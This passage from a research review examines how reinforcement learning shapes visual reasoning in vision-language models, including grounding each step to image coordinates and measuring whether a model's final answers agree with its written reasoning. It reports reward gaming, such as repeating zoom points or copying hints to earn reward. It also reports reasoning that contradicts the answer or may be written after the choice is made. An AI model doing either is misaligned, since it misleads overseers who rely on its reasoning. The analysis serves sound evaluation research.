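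*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) introduces VAPO, which rewards a model for correctly judging claims about the image at several points during its reasoning. This raised average accuracy from 49.0% with GRPO to 51.0%. A control that used claims unrelated to the image reached 49.8%, so about two fifths of the gain may not depend on visual content. Evaluations of other description methods would benefit from the same kind of control.

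### Linking each step to a place in the image

A developer can also ask the model for locations as evidence. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViGoRL, a method in which every reasoning step includes the coordinates of a point in the image. For example, a step might mention a chair and give the coordinates of the point where it stands.

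Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this format because the base model never wrote valid outputs to reinforce. The team therefore had Qwen2.5-VL-72B generate reasoning steps with coordinates for 1,500 questions. A search procedure explored different continuations and favoured those that led to correct answers, producing about 30,000 examples. Some included a false start and a correction. The team fine-tuned the smaller model on these examples before applying GRPO.

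The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three tests of spatial reasoning. The training questions came from SAT-2.

| Training | SAT-2 | BLINK | RoboSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 44.4% | 54.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 58.3% | 46.4% | 62.3% |
| GRPO | 50.0% | 46.5% | 69.7% |
| ViGoRL without coordinates | 58.7% | 45.4% | not reported |
| ViGoRL | 62.9% | 48.5% | 67.1% |

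On SAT-2, ViGoRL scored 12.9 points higher than GRPO, and the version without coordinates scored 8.7 points higher than GRPO, so the examples of good reasoning helped more than the coordinates did. On BLINK, ViGoRL without coordinates did no better than GRPO, and the coordinates added 3.1 points. On RoboSpatial, plain GRPO scored higher than ViGoRL, but with only 228 questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

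The format reward checks whether the coordinates are valid, not whether they point to the right object. Human reviewers judged that 72.8% of the points in a sample matched the description. In the rest, the response appeared to rest on visual evidence but pointed to the wrong place.

Sarch and colleagues also built a version in which the model gives the coordinates of a point and receives an enlarged view of that area, so a poor choice gives it an unhelpful view. With this version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 78.0% to 86.4% on V*Bench, a test of finding small details in large photographs. For the 3B model, zooming raised accuracy only from 79.1% to 81.2%, well within the margin of error.

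Zooming also gave the model new ways to game the format, such as requesting the same point repeatedly or not zooming at all. The team added a bonus of 0.2 for each new point at least 10 pixels from the earlier ones, up to four times. Without the bonus, the 3B model's accuracy was 78.0%. But ten pixels is a tiny distance in a large photograph, so a model could in principle earn the bonus by moving slightly each time.

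Later methods check the location itself. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) compares rewards for boxes and for points. The box reward increases with the overlap between the model's box and the target, and it improved average accuracy on all six benchmarks. The point reward checks only whether a point matches a target object, and it brought no clear gain. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) gives a 4B model boxes to guide its reasoning. On its version of the visual search test, the trained model scored 93.2% with its own boxes and 93.7% with the true ones, while random boxes lowered accuracy.

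A model can produce accurate boxes without using what is inside them. *H-GRPO* (2026) tests for this by masking the cited regions and asking the question again. Accuracy fell substantially, which is good evidence that the regions mattered, though masking can also remove surrounding context. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a similar test during training. It compares the effects of changing regions that should contain the evidence with the effects of changing similar regions that should not, and gives different rewards to responses with the same final answer.

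### When a description helps

These experiments support asking the model for a description when something checks that description, the model cannot pass the check by leaking the answer in it, and the relevant evidence can be described in words.

Checking the model's descriptions gave small but consistent gains. Xia and colleagues gained about 2 points from the caption reward, less than they had gained from the format alone. Training on the captions in PRCO and rewarding visual facts in Perception-R1 each added about 1.4 points. A weak check can be worse than none, as it was with the 7B judge. An unchecked description can also be wrong and mislead the reasoning that follows.

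A prompt instruction alone is not enough to prevent leaks. The filter in Visionary-R1 did not stop the model from reasoning in the caption when the drift penalty was low. Developers can check for leaks by reading sample captions during training and tracking how often the reasoning section is empty. It also makes sense to exclude questions that a language model can answer without a caption, because good and bad descriptions earn the same reward on them.

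Because the method has to put the evidence into words, it is most limited on tasks that are mainly visual. Miao and colleagues note that captions lose layout, texture, fine spatial relations and geometric detail. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised average accuracy by only 1.1%. It helped with deduction but gave little benefit, or did harm, in spotting differences between pictures, reasoning about three-dimensional space and counting patterns.

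Text can convey much more of the evidence in school mathematics and science questions. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only reasoning model answered more than 75% of the ViRL questions correctly when given captions from Qwen2.5-VL models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Some of those questions don't need an image, so the captions account for only part of that accuracy. The paper still recommends keeping the images in training, because training on text alone cannot improve the vision encoder.

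The form of the description can matter too. In *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (2025), the winning entry in a physics competition, o3 scored 55.5% from the image without a caption, 58.5% with its own ordinary description, and 61.5% with a description that followed a strict template for physics diagrams. Some of the comparisons used different models to write the descriptions, so the template may not explain the whole difference.

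A developer can test whether a task suits this approach before training. People or a strong model describe a few hundred of the images without giving the answers, and a language model then tries the questions with and without the descriptions. If the language model does well without them, almost any caption will earn the reward. If it does much worse with them than a vision-language model does with the images, the descriptions leave out evidence, and a caption reward would favour wording that helps the language model guess.

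## Checking that the written reasoning leads to the answer

A caption reward tests whether a model's description contains enough to answer the question, but not whether the model's answer agrees with its reasoning. In one response, a model counting the curtains in a picture concluded in its reasoning that there was exactly one, then chose the option for two, which was correct. A reward for the final answer gives this response full credit.

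In a study at Apple, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often the final answer matches the one reached in the written reasoning, a property called trace-answer consistency.

### Three ways to disturb the reasoning

The team tested five open models that others had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. SpaceR specialises in spatial reasoning, and ViGoRL-Spatial attaches image coordinates to its reasoning steps. Video-R1 was trained on both videos and images. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker were trained partly on chains of thought written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. The team used five sets of questions about counting, depth and position, such as whether a lamp is above a table.

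Each test changes the accompanying text but keeps the picture and the question the same:

- **Suppressed reasoning.** A program fills the reasoning section with a sentence announcing the final answer, so the model answers without reasoning.
- **Wrong start.** The program writes the opening of the model's reasoning, including a false claim such as "the lamp is not above the table". The model continues from there.
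- **Misleading caption.** The same kind of false claim appears before the question, as a caption.

The false claim usually comes from a randomly chosen wrong option. Variants of the last two tests add a phrase expressing doubt, such as "But I could be wrong."

### How reliable the consistency judgements are

A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the conclusion of each chain of thought matched the final answer. The reasoning could change direction as long as its last conclusion matched. The judge counted a missing answer as inconsistent and missing reasoning as consistent. A model could therefore get a perfect consistency score by answering without any reasoning, so developers should also track reasoning length.

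Two other language models judged the same responses, and all three agreed on 89 to 94% of them, depending on the question set. Zhao and colleagues also had people assess 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL, with three people per response. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority on 91.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

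People called 70.8% of the responses consistent and the judge called 65.3% consistent, so they would agree about 56% of the time by chance (0.708 × 0.653 + 0.292 × 0.347). They actually agreed 91.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.918 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.81. This is high.

The judge was somewhat too strict. It labelled 208 responses inconsistent, and people disagreed with it on 41 of them. Its mismatch rates are probably a few points too high, but by the human count 29% of the sampled responses still contradicted their own reasoning. Two thirds of the sample had a wrong start, so the rate on ordinary questions could be quite different.

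### Accuracy without the reasoning

Suppressing the reasoning usually made little difference to accuracy. The averages below give equal weight to the five question sets.

| Model | With reasoning | Reasoning suppressed | Largest change on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 71.6% | 72.3% | +6.2 points |
| Video-R1 | 68.7% | 68.4% | −1.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 69.2% | 68.6% | −2.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 72.3% | 72.5% | +1.3 |
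| ViGoRL-Spatial | 71.3% | 73.5% | +5.2 |

When reasoning normally, none of the five models improved on the 72.4% average of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they all started from. The two largest changes come from a set of only about 310 questions, where a single score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. But ViGoRL scored higher without reasoning than with it on all five sets. Zhao and colleagues write that Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed the most, which does not match these scores.

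Reasoning mattered more on some general benchmarks. Without it, VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4 points on MME-RealWorld, a test of everyday scenes, while Vision-R1 gained 4.2. The effect evidently depends on both the model and the task.

The written reasoning increased the models' confidence in their answers far more consistently than it improved their accuracy. When the team suppressed the reasoning, the entropy of the answer, which is high when the model is uncertain, rose for every model on all the sets reported. For Video-R1, it rose from 0.26 to 3.05 on one set.

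### What misleading text does

Wrong starts and misleading captions lowered accuracy substantially. With VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, a wrong start reduced the probability of the correct option to close to zero. Adding a phrase expressing doubt recovered much of the loss on the spatial questions.

A caption that said only "This is an image." hardly changed accuracy, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. A correct caption raised accuracy, but adding doubt to it lowered accuracy again, so the models were reacting to the expression of doubt rather than checking the caption against the picture.

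Having to pick an answer doesn't explain the models' errors either. When the team added an "I'm not sure" option, the models chose it for 0.3% to 10% of the questions with misleading captions, and their average accuracy fell slightly.

A further experiment gives exact figures for a different task, in which the model draws a box around a described object. The misleading text placed an object on the wrong side of the image. The score is the area where the model's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

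| Model | Overlap lost with misleading caption | Overlap lost with wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

Three of the four reasoning models lost more to the caption than the models they came from. But further training does not always have this effect. InternVL3-8B lost 20%, while SenseNova-SI, a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost only 2%.

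Irrelevant text can lower accuracy. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The Earth is actually flat" to school science questions. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 82.3% for VL-Rethinker and from 87.0% to 80.4% for MM-Eureka, both reasoning models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no such training, fell from 85.9% to 79.0%, so the reasoning training gave little or no protection.

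Distracting images generally did less harm. Placing one beside the original picture raised the accuracy of these three models by 6 to 7 points, which is hard to explain and suggests that the two versions of the questions differed in some other way. The study also reports that only 2.87% of VL-Rethinker's answers changed from right to wrong with the added text. This contradicts the net loss of almost 6 points on the same questions, so the study's analysis of how the reasoning changed is hard to interpret.

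### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Some models withstood a wrong start to their reasoning much better than others. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) places SpaceR, ViGoRL and Video-R1 in the more resistant group, and VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 in the less resistant one. But the most resistant models also contradicted their own reasoning most often. In one example, the wrong start placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR reasoned from there to the conclusion that they were at the top, then correctly answered "bottom right".

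Part of this pattern follows from the design of the test. After a wrong start, a model can reach the right answer in two ways:

accuracy = share with corrected reasoning and a matching answer + share with uncorrected reasoning and a right answer.

Suppose two models both score 60%, but one corrects its reasoning on 50% of the questions and contradicts it on 10%, while the other corrects it on 10% and contradicts it on 50%. Only the first model's reasoning would help a reader check the answer. A model that often answers correctly after a wrong start, but rarely corrects the reasoning, has to be inconsistent. The test's design cannot fully explain the inconsistency, because the same models were also the least consistent on ordinary questions.

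SpaceR's answers seem to depend mostly on something other than the written argument. Zhao and colleagues used the probability that a model normally gives the right option to predict whether it would stay correct after a wrong start. When a question on which SpaceR stayed correct was paired with one on which it did not, this probability was higher for the first question in 94.5% of pairs. The figure was 61.1% for VLAA-Thinker and 63.7% for Vision-R1, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so their answers depended more on the text they had been given.

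SpaceR's resistance did not extend to drawing boxes, where a wrong start reduced the overlap by 80%. Developers should therefore repeat the test on each kind of output the model will produce.

Misleading captions caused fewer mismatches. Right answers with contradictory reasoning made up about 10 to 15% of responses. Most models' wrong answers agreed with their reasoning, because the reasoning was also based on the caption. Many of the right answers came from models that described the picture from scratch without mentioning the caption. This approach works when the caption is false, but it doesn't show that the model detected the conflict.

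Including image coordinates in the reasoning did not prevent mismatches with the final answer. Given a misleading caption and a phrase of doubt, ViGoRL generated a long argument that some shelves were closer to the camera than some books, with coordinates at each step. It then gave the correct answer, "books".

### Closed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Misleading text lowered their accuracy less, and a phrase expressing doubt often restored it almost completely. Their answers also matched their reasoning much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and robust.

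The comparison is not quite equal. Nobody outside the companies can write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, so the team put the wrong start in the prompt and told the model to continue from it. A claim from a user may be easier for a model to reject than one in its own reasoning. The team also excluded empty responses and refusals from the closed models' accuracy. o3 and o4-mini reason in hidden text before they reply, so their visible reasoning may be a summary written after the answer was settled, which would make it easier to keep consistent with the answer.

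The closed models still made some of the same errors. One called a cooler a "bucket" to make the picture fit the caption. When a caption said that a picture contained no bananas, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four but treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle and answered zero. The answer followed from the reasoning but was wrong about the picture. Treating the caption as a premise was a defensible reading of an odd prompt, since the caption came directly before the question and nothing marked it as unreliable.

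### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

To find out when the mismatches arise, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it at intervals. A response earned 0.1 for the right format and 1 if its answer was also correct. The basic training set had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. A second version added the geometry problems from Geometry3K.

A third version also added hints to the spatial and counting questions. Each time one of these questions came up, it had a 10% chance of carrying each of four hints: a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct start to the reasoning, or a wrong start. The other 60% of the time, it had no hint. The team included correct hints because a model trained with only wrong ones could learn to reject every hint without looking at the picture.

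During training, accuracy rose on both ordinary questions and questions with misleading text. The version with hints became almost as accurate with a wrong caption as with none. It improved less when its reasoning was started for it incorrectly, although both kinds of misleading text appeared equally often in its training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a caption as background information but tends strongly to continue reasoning that has already begun.

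Consistency between the reasoning and the answer generally fell over the same period, even on ordinary questions, and the hints did not prevent this. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning concludes, so it doesn't encourage consistency.

Results in these comparisons varied between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data. If repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. Averaging four runs of each recipe would reduce it to 1.4. This variation makes the reported benefit of adding geometry problems particularly uncertain, because they made up only about 4% of the data. The near-complete recovery with wrong captions is a larger effect and easier to trust.

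### Rewarding consistency

One remedy is to credit a correct answer only when the reasoning supports it. The team did this during training, with Qwen3 as the judge. Accuracy and consistency then stayed close together, and on ordinary questions the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally rose. A Qwen3 model also judged the final results, so they may look better than they are. The trained model still relied too heavily on misleading text. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also proposes reinforcement learning that takes consistency into account.

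Training with both the new reward and the hints was unstable and often collapsed. In one test, a caption mislabelled the carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery. The model trained with both repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained with hints alone described the picture again and answered "carrot sticks".

The two changes can work against each other. Suppose a model reads the picture correctly 70% of the time, and its reasoning matches its answer in 70% of those cases. Suppose also that half the hints are correct.

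| Strategy on questions with hints | Reward for accuracy alone | Reward for accuracy with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the picture | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Copy the hint | 0.50 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 |

Copying never creates a mismatch, so the consistency requirement doesn't reduce its reward. With these numbers, copying goes from clearly worse to slightly better. This fits Zhao and colleagues' proposed explanation that correct hints became an easy source of reward. Making most of the hints wrong would lower the reward for copying, but on questions with two options the model could then learn to choose the option that the hint doesn't give.

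The calculation also suggests introducing the changes in sequence, starting with the consistency of the model's own visual reasoning. If training first raised that consistency to 90%, looking at the picture would earn 0.63 and copying would still earn 0.50. Nobody has reported testing this.

### Consistent reasoning may still not be the real reasoning

Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the trace is consistent with the answer. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the written reasoning reports how the model actually reached its answer. A model could choose an option because of how the option is worded and then write a description of the picture that supports it, much as the text-only radiology model explained scans it had never received. The trace and answer would be consistent even though the description played no part in the choice.

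A model can be highly consistent even when it uses a shortcut. The open models were more consistent on MMBench, a general benchmark, than on the spatial questions. The team suggests that models can answer many MMBench questions from general knowledge or cues in the text alone, which makes it easy to write reasoning that agrees with the answer.

Testing the stronger claim requires an intervention. A developer can edit the caption or reasoning that the model has written, let the model finish from there, and count how often the answer changes to match. If the answer rarely changes, the text probably had little influence. Zhao and colleagues cite several recent studies that find only a weak link between the visual evidence and the written reasoning, using interventions, edits of this kind or checks of individual steps. Their own test with wrong starts is similar, except that a program wrote the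 text instead of the model.

Suppose someone changes "three legs" to "four legs" in a model's caption while the model still has the image. If the model always follows such edits, it is using its caption without checking it against the image. If it ignores the edit, it may be checking the image, or it may have settled on an answer before it wrote anything. Repeating the test without the image helps to separate these cases, because the caption is then the only source for what the image shows. If the answer follows the edit when the image is withheld but not when it is available, that is good evidence that the model can use both.

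In text-only research that the Apple team cites, researchers planted hints in prompts, and models often used the hints to reach the right answer without mentioning them in their reasoning.

### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Longer reasoning may also lead the model to use the picture less. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. On five visual perception benchmarks, the reasoning models all invented more details or made more errors. Their attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, went less to the image and more to the instructions, and this shift increased as the reasoning grew longer.

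Attention to the image would decline somewhat in any model as the reasoning gets longer, because a fixed total of attention is divided among all the tokens. If 400 image tokens and 100 text tokens received equal attention, the image would get 80% of the total. After another 500 tokens of reasoning, still with equal attention to each token, it would get 40%. But the added length would also reduce attention to the instructions, which instead increased, so length probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

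To test the effect on accuracy, the team made the same models reason for longer or shorter. One method sets a limit on the number of tokens, and another adds the word "Wait" to prolong the reasoning. A third adjusts the internal activations h at each layer:

h_new = h + α(h_long − h_short),

where h_long and h_short are the average activations during long and short chains of thought. A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. Accuracy generally rose with length at first and then fell. Mathematical problems benefited from longer reasoning than questions about what was visible, so no single limit suited both.

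In *More Thinking, Less Seeing*, leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, whereas it made little difference in most of the Apple tests. The two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement. *More Thinking, Less Seeing* included mathematics, where the answer depends more on the intermediate steps than it does when the question is whether a lamp is above a table.

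Liu and colleagues also propose RH-AUC, a score for the balance between reasoning and perception. They test a model at several reasoning lengths, rescale its accuracy on each kind of task to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the area under the curve of perception against reasoning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Average length on perception questions | RH-AUC |
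|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 163 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 188 | 0.54 |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 60.3% | 140 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 140 | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 90 | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 110 | 0.52 |

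The two models with the longest outputs had the lowest perception accuracy, but they were also the only two trained on example chains of thought before reinforcement learning, so either difference could be responsible. More training data did not reliably help. R1-OneVision had about 157,000 training examples and the lowest RH-AUC, while MM-R1 had 6,000 and the second highest. The team acknowledges that comparisons between existing models cannot establish causes, and that all the models it compared share the Qwen2.5-VL design.

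RH-AUC needs careful interpretation because rescaling removes information about a model's accuracy. ThinkLite-VL has the best perception accuracy in the table but a lower RH-AUC than a 3-billion-parameter version of Ocean-R1, which scored 52.8% on perception. A developer would learn more from the unscaled curves and from how much accuracy the model loses at each reasoning length when the image is withheld. If that loss shrank as the reasoning grew longer, it would be much more direct evidence than attention that the model was using the image less.
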